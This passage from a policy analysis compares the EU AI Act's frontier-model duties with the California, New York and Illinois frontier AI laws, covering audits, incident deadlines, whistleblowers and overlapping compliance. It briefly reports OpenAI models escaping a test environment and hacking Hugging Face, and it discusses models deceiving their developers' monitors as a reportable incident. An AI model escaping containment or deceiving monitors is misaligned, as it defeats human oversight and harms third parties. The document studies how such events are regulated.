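The choice of authority may also affect which incidents a state notices. Several of the best-known frontier incidents of 2026 involved hacking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The victims of such an attack are likely to call a cybersecurity agency. In Italy that agency is also the market surveillance authority for AI, so information about cyberattacks and about AI systems reaches the same organization. Germany separates the roles but requires the Bundesnetzagentur and the cybersecurity authority to share relevant observations. In Ireland, whether this information is shared will depend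 largely on how well the planned central office connects the 15 bodies.

The value of this information became clearer in November 2026, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission's questions included how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The companies may know the answers best, but they have reasons to present them favourably. An authority that has heard from the victims could check what the companies tell the Commission.

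### The governments' weight in changing the Act

National governments can also affect the duties on frontier models by changing the Act. An amendment normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and a majority in the European Parliament. France, Germany and Italy, which opposed binding duties for these models in 2023, have almost half of that population. They could block a proposal to tighten the duties if any fourth state joined them. Loosening the duties would be harder because it would need both majorities.

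National delays have already contributed to one amendment, which postponed the high-risk rules. This gave the states that had missed their own deadline more time before their authorities had to enforce those rules. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels merely bought time. A separate safety concern is that governments may learn that they can get more time by implementing the Act slowly.

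This has not happened to the frontier duties so far, and the excuse would be weaker for them because they never depended on the national authorities. A government that wanted to weaken these duties would have to argue openly that they were too costly or unnecessary.

### Whether central supervision solves the problem

Defenders of central supervision can argue that a frontier model has the same weights in every member state. One competent supervisor is enough to find that a developer skipped a test or left its weights unprotected, and adding 27 national opinions would take up scarce experts' time without making the model safer. The planned staff of Germany's Bundesnetzagentur is about as large as the AI Office's AI safety unit, which has about 40 people, but it will have to cover hiring tools, schools and power grids. Few of them are likely to be able to test whether a model helps with a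 pathogen.

The AI Office can only act on what it knows, and much of that comes from the companies it supervises. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue in an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations. National authorities, downstream companies and whistleblowers give the AI Office evidence from outside the provider. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) notes that effective enforcement also depends on states naming their authorities properly and giving them enough resources. This applies to the products in which many faults first become visible.

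This reply is convincing for harms that appear after release, such as an agent that attacks a company's network or a safeguard that fails in one language, but much weaker for dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused. Even a well-staffed market surveillance authority in Copenhagen would probably never discover that a model could help design a pathogen, because doing so takes specialized tests and deep access to the model. The open letter itself asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim about their computing power and test results. For the most severe risks, that capacity would probably help more than completing the list of national authorities.

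## How the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois differ

California, New York and Illinois each have their own statute, whereas EU member states share one text and differ in how well they apply it. Even so, long passages in the three state statutes match almost word for word. Two differences can change how a developer works. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, and New York has given an office the power to add reporting rules. Most of the other differences affect only what a company files and where. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the gaps between the California and New York laws "minor but meaningful" and consider the overall convergence more important.

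### Two tiers of developer

All three laws put some duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but some summaries apply the $500 million revenue test to every duty. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, an overview of the Illinois act by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, describes the act's targets as companies with revenue above $500 million. The news site MeriTalk also writes that the act applies to large frontier developers.

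In all three states, a start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. California and Illinois bar it from punishing safety staff for reporting a danger. None of the three states requires it to write a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments, register with the state or hire an auditor.

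The mistake matters less than it might, because the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. If the start-up hides an incident, it breaks the law, but no attorney general can seek a civil penalty from it under those clauses. At least in California, though, safety staff can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's work is. Money from investors does not count, so a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would stay in the lower tier, even if its model were the most capable in the world. A small laboratory controlled by a large technology company falls in the upper tier because its affiliates' revenue is included.

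### The three texts side by side

The table is based on the enacted texts of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as reproduced by AGORA; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; and the Illinois General Assembly's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315).

| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
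| Covered developers | Two tiers, divided at $500 million in revenue | Same, but academic research at New York's accredited colleges is exempt | Same as California |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers describe how they "approach" ten subjects | Large developers describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same ten | California's wording, from 2028 |
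| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Internal use of models | Large developers send risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | No clause | Special protection for safety staff, and a wider general law |
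| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
| Registration | None | Every two years, for large developers | Every year, for large developers |
| Rulemaking power | Only to recognize equivalent federal incident rules | General power to implement the act and add reporting duties | No general power |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general for incidents |
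| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The first three rows matter most to a developer working out whether the laws apply to it. A company that knows whether California's law applies to it almost always knows whether the other two states' laws do.

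### From SB 1047 to a shared template

California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely and prohibited them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required yearly audits and, as CSIS notes, put duties on companies that provide computing power.

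Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He considered it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology industry association. He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Other critics argued that, as technology advanced, fixed thresholds could capture routine work and miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom's warning and the critics' objection also apply to SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and leaves any change to the legislature. The veto therefore reduced developers' obligations more than it changed which models the law covers.

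After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, after outside experts had reviewed a draft in March. Loring, in *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, describes the report's approach as "trust but verify". The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, governments collect reports of harmful events, and lawmakers use thresholds they can adapt. It also supported evaluations by outside experts. It did not propose a specific bill, as Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* points out, so legislators still had to decide which recommendations should become legal duties.

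SB 53 was already before the legislature, but in early July 2025 it dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, as Bennett (2025), in *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes. Wiener then expanded it to put the report's recommendations into law. Opposition from industry led lawmakers to narrow it again in early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists thirteen changes, including these:

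- Lawmakers removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.
- They excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They replaced the publication of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries to the state.

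Anthropic supported the bill, and groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The Senate accepted the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law kept most of the trust in the report's "trust but verify" approach but little of the verification.

New York's legislature had passed its own, stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, the bill required them to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that kill over 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also banned them from releasing a model that would create such a risk.

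Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned at the time that developers would have to follow a different version from the one she had signed. The replacement text reached the legislature on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. It replaced the training-cost test with California's revenue test, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that it lowered the fines but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York gave up its limits on what a developer may release but gained an office, which California lacks, that has its own rulemaking power and is funded by developers.

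Illinois took longer to adopt the same template. A bill from February 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), already included a yearly audit requirement, but SB 315 became law instead. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. The Senate replaced its contents through floor amendments and passed it on 21 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. MeriTalk gives the votes as 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Levi and colleagues. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the three laws what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set".

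### What the states gave up and what Illinois restored

Three strong duties disappeared between 2024 and 2026, and Illinois brought back one of them.

No enacted state law requires a developer to be able to shut its model down. CSIS calls that requirement one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047 and finds it in none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Developers must now describe how they would respond to a critical safety incident, and they may promise a shutdown. But if a developer hasn't promised one and then loses control of a model, the laws require only a report, and only once someone has been hurt or the event otherwise meets the definition of an incident. For this kind of risk, a duty that applies in advance would protect people better than a duty to report afterwards.

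The ban on releasing a model of unreasonable risk is also gone. It would have let a court judge a release against a standard from outside the company, whereas under the current laws the company writes its own. The usual objection is that nobody yet knows how to say in advance which risks are unreasonable, so a developer could not be sure that a release was legal. The standard is vague, but courts in other fields have long handled vague standards of care. John Bailey makes a related case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. However, a broad standard such as "unreasonable risk" does not go out of date as a detailed rule does.

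The Institute for Law & AI had defended the original RAISE Act on political grounds, arguing that if laws like it failed, the likely result was a worse law or none, not a better one. New York's final law was weaker and took effect later, which partly supports the warning.

An early version of RAISE and the summer version of SB 53 included the mandatory audits from SB 1047, but lawmakers removed them from both. Illinois's SB 315 restored the audits, starting two years earlier than they would have under SB 53. It did not restore the shutdown duty or the release ban, so an auditor can judge a release only against the company's own rules.

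### The Illinois audit

In California and New York, a large developer's framework must cover its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A company may therefore comply even if it describes very little use of third parties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

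The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, and a company that enters the upper tier later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on company premises and take no notes.

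The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and why. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have enough power to do their jobs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

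Illinois's audit requirement should have much of its effect before the auditor arrives. If a company's framework says that a committee will review test results before each release, California law already requires the company to hold that review, but no outsider routinely asks for proof. An Illinois auditor will want to see the minutes, the results the committee reviewed and some evidence that it could have delayed the release. Latham & Watkins advises developers to prepare before 2028, for example by documenting how they escalate incidents and having the board or one of its committees oversee catastrophic risk. A company that follows this advice changes how it makes decisions, even if the auditor later finds nothing wrong.

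The statute requires the auditor to assess whether the developer complied with "this Section", which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them unless the developer made promises about them in its framework.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also notes that a company is judged mainly against its own framework. This could give a company a reason to promise less, because an auditor can test a commitment to run a named experiment much more easily than one to "consider appropriate measures". Publication limits this somewhat, because a developer that weakens its framework has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so researchers and journalists can compare it with the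 old one.

Audit findings in Illinois could also lead to penalties in California and New York. A developer will probably use one framework for all three states, and breaking it is punishable in each. If the auditor publicly reports a violation, the attorneys general of California and New York would have a lead for their own cases.

### New York's power to add rules

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks to the office.

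A first incident report under New York's act can be very short, because the act requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. If a model deceived the company's monitors, New York's office might learn little about the cause from this report. The office could then require developers to explain in a later report how the deception worked and what they had changed. California's Office of Emergency Services could request the same information, but the legislature would have to amend SB 53 to make providing it compulsory. The Illinois agency can design forms and procedures but also lacks a general power to add duties.

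This power partly addresses Bailey's concern that technology changes faster than rules, because an office can revise a list of required facts more quickly than a legislature can pass a bill. It also leaves developers with less certainty, since a company that builds its reporting system for the 2027 rules may have to rebuild it a year later. The power mainly concerns information, so the office probably could not use it to ban a release. Nor could the office lower the compute threshold, which the act fixes. Until the office adopts rules under this power, New York's reporting duties stay close to California's.

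### Whistleblowers and federal substitutes

The laws also differ in employee protection, which is most detailed in California. If a safety worker there shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the developer pay the worker's legal fees. This part of SB 53 also covers foundation models in general, so a safety worker at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from a model below the compute threshold.

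Illinois protects safety staff in similar terms but limits the risks covered to those from frontier models. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a breach of SB 315 in good faith, including an engineer or accountant outside the safety team. New York's amended act has no whistleblower clause, so staff there depend on other employment law. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so California's rules probably cover more of the relevant employees than the other two states' rules.

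The three laws also treat federal rules differently. California and New York may recognize a federal rule on incident reporting as equivalent to their own. A developer that follows the recognized rule satisfies the state's incident-reporting duties but must still meet the law's other requirements. In Illinois, a developer that follows a recognized federal rule can satisfy all of SB 315, but the state may recognize a rule only if it requires an independent audit at least substantially equivalent to the one in Illinois. A federal rule that covered only incident reporting could therefore replace part of the California and New York laws but no part of the Illinois law. None of the three laws lets a developer substitute compliance with EU rules.

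### Differences that mostly change paperwork

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register, but neither act makes registration depend on how safe their models are. Registration looks like the toughest of the remaining duties because, as with a licence, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The registration fees may matter more than the forms, because they pay for the staff who read the reports.

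New York requires a developer's framework to describe practices "in detail." The attorney general could argue that a general statement about testing doesn't meet this requirement, even though it might pass in California. A developer with one public framework would then have to write all of it to New York's standard. No court has interpreted the phrase, so how much detail developers add may depend on how cautious their lawyers are.

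The other differences require small adjustments. A company must send its internal risk summaries to three agencies, publish the risk summaries in its transparency reports in machine-readable form for Illinois, and report incidents sooner in New York and Illinois than in California. The higher penalty for repeat violations in those two states is also unlikely to change much on its own, because $3 million is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company in the upper tier and a far smaller share for the largest ones. Latham & Watkins expects companies already complying with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before 2028.

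### States that override their own cities

SB 53 overrides any local rule in California adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot require its own audit of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it can still regulate other subjects, such as its police force's use of AI. The Assembly committee lists the override among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

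Illinois goes further and makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state. The clause mentions only frontier models, which would leave Chicago free to regulate hiring software, for example, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as reserving AI regulation in general. New York's act has no such clause. California and Illinois have thus accepted, for their own cities, the argument that opponents of state laws make in Washington, that one set of rules is easier to follow than many. One difference is that both states imposed their own duties when they removed the cities' power.

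### Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts

Michigan (House Bill 4668) and Massachusetts (Senate Bill 2630) have considered similar laws. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, says both bills are at earlier stages than the Illinois law and that Michigan's is not close to final approval. The Michigan bill would require an audit, as the Illinois law does, but CSIS warns that lawmakers may remove that requirement, as they did in California. The Massachusetts bill, like the California and New York laws, would only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. If both bills passed in their present form, five states would have frontier laws and two of them would require an audit.

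## When one developer must obey every regime at once

From January 2027, a large frontier developer that sells its models in the EU and throughout the United States will owe overlapping duties to the AI Office and three states. The cost of this overlap and any safety benefit depend on how the duties fit together.

**Duplication** means that one act satisfies both duties. Two duties are duplicates if a document that only just meets either law could be sent unchanged to the other authority and meet the other law too.

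When duties accumulate, a developer can satisfy both only by meeting the stricter one. A report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, but a report filed on the fifteenth day misses a 72-hour deadline.

Two laws **conflict** when a company cannot obey both while staying in both markets. If leaving a market counted as a way to comply, there would be almost no conflicts, because a company can usually leave.

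### How the main duties fit together

Most duties are the same in all three states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require "identical", which is right except that New York requires more detail. All three states also let a developer put its transparency report inside a system card, the long technical document that companies often publish with a new model. Each year, the developer sends the same four summaries of its internal risk assessments to three agencies.

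State and EU requirements usually add up, but neither set is stricter on every point. The EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires more content in a developer's safety framework. A signatory's framework must define tiers of risk and say which safeguards each tier requires. It must also include a forecast that no state requires, an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

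The states are stricter about publication. They require a large developer to publish its framework, with redactions, whereas the Code requires only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could meet both sets of rules by publishing one framework with everything the EU requires, and Californians could then read a forecast that only the EU requires. But it could also write a less detailed framework for the states and give the fuller one to the AI Office.

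Other duties are easier to combine. The states make developers keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and the Code makes them keep technical documentation for ten years after a model's release, so a cautious company keeps everything for at least ten. A developer can also pay for the Illinois audit without breaking any other law.

### Whether any duties truly conflict

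Redactions avoid what looks like the most obvious conflict, between publication and confidentiality. A transparency report on a model's biological skills could help an attacker, and a description of security measures could help a thief. The state laws allow redactions, and the Code lets companies remove sensitive material from public summaries. The developer can therefore publish a redacted version and send the AI Office an unredacted one, which the Code requires unless national security laws that bind the company require redactions.

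Fast reporting can also make reports less accurate. A developer that reports a theft after three days may get the facts wrong, and the state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and they let the developer amend its incident report.

Export controls come closest to creating a true conflict. The US directive of June 2026, which CSIS describes, blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and its own experts are mostly Europeans. If both rules applied to the same model, Anthropic would have to either break American law by giving those experts access or risk an EU fine by refusing. The Code's national security exception would not help, because it covers only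 redactions in reports. The conflict would still be narrow. A model that no foreigner may use is hardly on the EU market, so the problem would mainly arise for a model already on sale in Europe when such a directive was issued. The Commission might also be able to avoid the conflict by having US citizens run the tests.

Conflict is therefore rare, and it comes from a national security measure rather than from differences among the frontier laws.

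### The incident deadlines

The regimes differ most on incident reporting. The Code sets four deadlines, depending on the harm, while the states each set one general deadline and a shorter one for emergencies.

| Event | EU Code of Practice | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident | 72 hours, if it is a critical safety incident |
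| Theft of model weights, with nobody hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Theft of model weights that leads to death or injury | 5 days for the theft | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A death that the model helped cause | 10 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident | 72 hours, if it is a critical safety incident |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident | 72 hours, if it is a critical safety incident |
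| A model deceives its developer's monitors and this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No report unless it causes one of the harms above | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A critical safety incident puts lives in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

CSIS gives Illinois's general deadline as 15 days, but the enacted statute from the state's General Assembly sets it at 72 hours, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also gives 72 hours.

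The deadlines also start at different moments. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Illinois's starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the deadline starts at the same point as in Illinois or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and they also apply if it only suspects the link "with reasonable likelihood". A company that waits for its investigators to be certain could therefore miss a deadline everywhere except California.

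### Stolen weights, hour by hour

Suppose that in February 2027 a large San Francisco developer that has signed the Code finds that intruders have copied the weights of its best model.

**At hour 0**, security staff confirm the theft. The Code gives the developer five days, until hour 120, to report it to the AI Office. No state reporting deadline starts yet, because the theft has not led to death or injury.

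**At hour 20**, staff find messages in which the thieves discuss using the model to attack hospital networks. Lives now seem to be in danger. The 24-hour rule appears to have been written for this situation, but read literally, it does not apply yet. It applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk", and on a literal reading there is no such incident until somebody has been hurt. A court might read the rule more broadly, since a warning is most useful before the attack. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but under this wording a lawyer could advise waiting.

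**Hour 60.** The attackers shut down hospital systems in Chicago and Madrid, patients are injured, and the developer learns that its model was involved. The theft is now a critical safety incident in all three states. These deadlines follow:

| Deadline | Who receives the report | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 84 | An appropriate authority, such as the police, if more people are in imminent danger | No set contents |
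| Hour 108 | AI Office, if the disruption is serious and irreversible | The harm and victims, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and other basic facts |
| Hour 120 | AI Office, for the theft | The same |
| Hour 132 | New York's new office, and the Illinois agency and attorney general | The date, why the event qualifies and a short description |
| Hour 420 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same short facts |

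If a patient dies, the Code's ten-day deadline also applies, but the company will probably have reported the attack by then.

Before the attack, the Code's five-day deadline is the only one that clearly applies. Afterwards, the 24-hour rule comes first, followed by the Code's two-day deadline if the hospitals cannot restore their systems. California's 15-day deadline almost never matters to a developer that also operates in New York or Illinois. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* similarly predicts that companies may design their incident response around New York's deadline. Layering the rules therefore speeds up reporting. California's officials will probably hear sooner than their own law requires, because the company will have the report ready for the other two states.

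The EU also requires much more information than the states, which require only the short first report. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyze the root cause, including which safeguards failed. In November 2025 the European Commission published a template with fields for this information (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

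The public learns little from the state reports. All three states exempt them from freedom of information requests and will publish only anonymized, combined figures once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### A theft that no state hears about

If the police arrest the thieves at hour 50, before the attack, the developer must still report the theft to the AI Office in Brussels. The frontier laws do not require it to tell any American agency, even if its headquarters, its staff and the stolen files are all in California. If the developer has not signed the Code, the five-day deadline does not apply, but the AI Act still requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay.

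This is a serious gap, because a copy of the weights stays dangerous as long as somebody has it. The thieves could have sold a copy before their arrest, and officials who knew could warn hospitals or look for the buyer.

New York's original act would have covered some of these cases. According to JD Supra, that version defined a safety incident by evidence of increased risk of critical harm, and its examples included the compromise or release of weights. The amendment that aligned New York with California replaced this with California's definition, which Illinois then copied, so all three laws now have the same gap. The difference between the states would have been easy to comply with, since reporting a theft in New York would break no rule in California.

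State laws do cover one event that the Code does not, when a model deceives its developer's monitors in a way that is alarming but harmless. The Code would treat this as a near miss at most, and companies must report near misses only as background to a serious incident. A developer under both regimes has to report more kinds of warning signs than a developer under either one.

### Which models and harms each side covers

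CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and concludes that in practice the state laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is doubtful, because the laws depend on the computation a developer actually used, which developers rarely publish for their newest models. An outside estimate can therefore miss a model that its developer knows is covered.

Projections suggest that the number of models above the US and EU compute thresholds will grow rapidly. Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned the Commission that the threshold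 might soon cover models well behind the frontier, and asked it to raise the threshold or make it easier for a company to contest its place in the tier. Otherwise, the AI Office could spend scarce expert time on fairly ordinary models.

The EU's Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The state laws cover risks similar to the first three but leave out manipulation. If a model became very good at persuading voters with false personal messages, its developer would have to assess that risk for the AI Office, but not for California or New York.

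The regimes differ even more on which harms developers must report. The state laws focus mostly on mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, whereas the Code requires a report on even a single death. If a chatbot encouraged one person to commit suicide, the developer might have to report to the AI Office within ten days, while the state frontier laws would normally require nothing.

A developer that assesses its model for the EU therefore does most of the assessment the states require, along with much that they don't.

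### What companies publish

The four regimes allow a company to use one framework for all of them. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that compared several companies' public frameworks with the Code and found they had much in common. This overlap is to be expected, since the companies' frameworks came before the laws.

Some companies separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other regulations, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Using one framework for several laws avoids writing a new one for each government. Keeping the voluntary policy separate may also limit legal risk, because California's penalty for breaking a framework may not cover promises made only in the voluntary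 policy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), changed the legal status of these documents more than the topics they cover. Breaking earlier promises had few consequences. CSIS cites a tracker that graded leading companies on the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. A bad grade was embarrassing, but a large developer that breaks its published framework can now face a civil penalty.

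### The cost and the patchwork objection

Judging by the duties, testing is probably the most expensive part of compliance. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and calls for qualified teams, enough computing power and access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. A developer does not have to repeat these tests for each state, because the state reports summarize assessments it has already made.

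The extra state work is mostly legal and administrative. Suppose a developer hires 20 people for it, at $300,000 each per year including overheads. The yearly cost is $6 million, which is 1.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line and 0.06% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The real number of staff could be higher or lower, and the Illinois audit would add to the cost, but the revenue line matters because the same work takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

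Opponents of state regulation expect the burden to grow. OpenAI (2025) told Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" and pointed to 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, says New York's law creates "another unique state standard" and cites the 72-hour deadline as one difference from California's.

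Davis Wright Tremaine, by contrast, argues that the three laws are so similar that they have become a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. This describes the current frontier laws better than the patchwork objection does. Most of the 1,000 bills concerned other uses of AI, and a 72-hour deadline doesn't force a company to do anything that California forbids. The patchwork objection is stronger as a warning about the future, because each legislature can amend its own law and New York's office can add reporting duties without consulting the other states. If ten states required ten different incident forms, completing them would take staff away from an emergency, even if no two forms conflicted.

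### Letting one regime count for another

An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy one law by complying with another, which reduces duplication. By default, compliance with one law doesn't excuse a breach of another, and the New York and Illinois acts explicitly make their duties cumulative with those under other laws.

Under California's clause, in the text AGORA reproduces, a developer can declare that it will follow a federal incident-reporting rule that the state has recognized as equivalent, instead of filing a separate state report. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law, so the state's attorney general can still sue a large developer.

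It may also deprive California of information, because the federal rule doesn't have to require a report to the state. New York's version is better because it fixes this with almost no extra work for the company. The developer must send New York's office a copy of each federal incident report at the same time.

The different deadlines could make these clauses hard to use together. A draft federal bill from 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum compares with the state laws, would give developers 15 days to report an incident. If Congress enacted that deadline and left the state laws in force, California could treat it as equivalent. New York and Illinois probably could not, because their deadline is 72 hours.

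None of these clauses covers EU rules, although OpenAI had asked California to recognize them. In the August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) proposed that the state treat developers as compliant if they signed onto a framework such as the EU's Code or had an agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. PYMNTS quotes the letter as recommending "policies that avoid duplication and inconsistencies" between state requirements and those of similar democratic governments. OpenAI had announced a week before the letter that it intended to sign the Code.

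The proposal has some merit, since the Code is stricter than California's law on testing, risk tiers and most incidents. A company that follows it does most of what California requires. But a company could sign the Code without following it, and California would have had to rely on the AI Office to notice. The state could also have lost its confidential summaries of internal risks and its reports of deceptive models, since the Code doesn't require companies to send it either one. A narrower clause could let a company use its EU framework as its California framework if it published it, and leave the state's own reports and penalties in place.

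## Which regulators can enforce their frontier rules

Accepting a developer's EU framework in place of a Californian one makes sense only if officials in Brussels can enforce it. To enforce a duty, an authority must be able to obtain the relevant facts, judge what they mean, order the company to make changes, and punish breaches.

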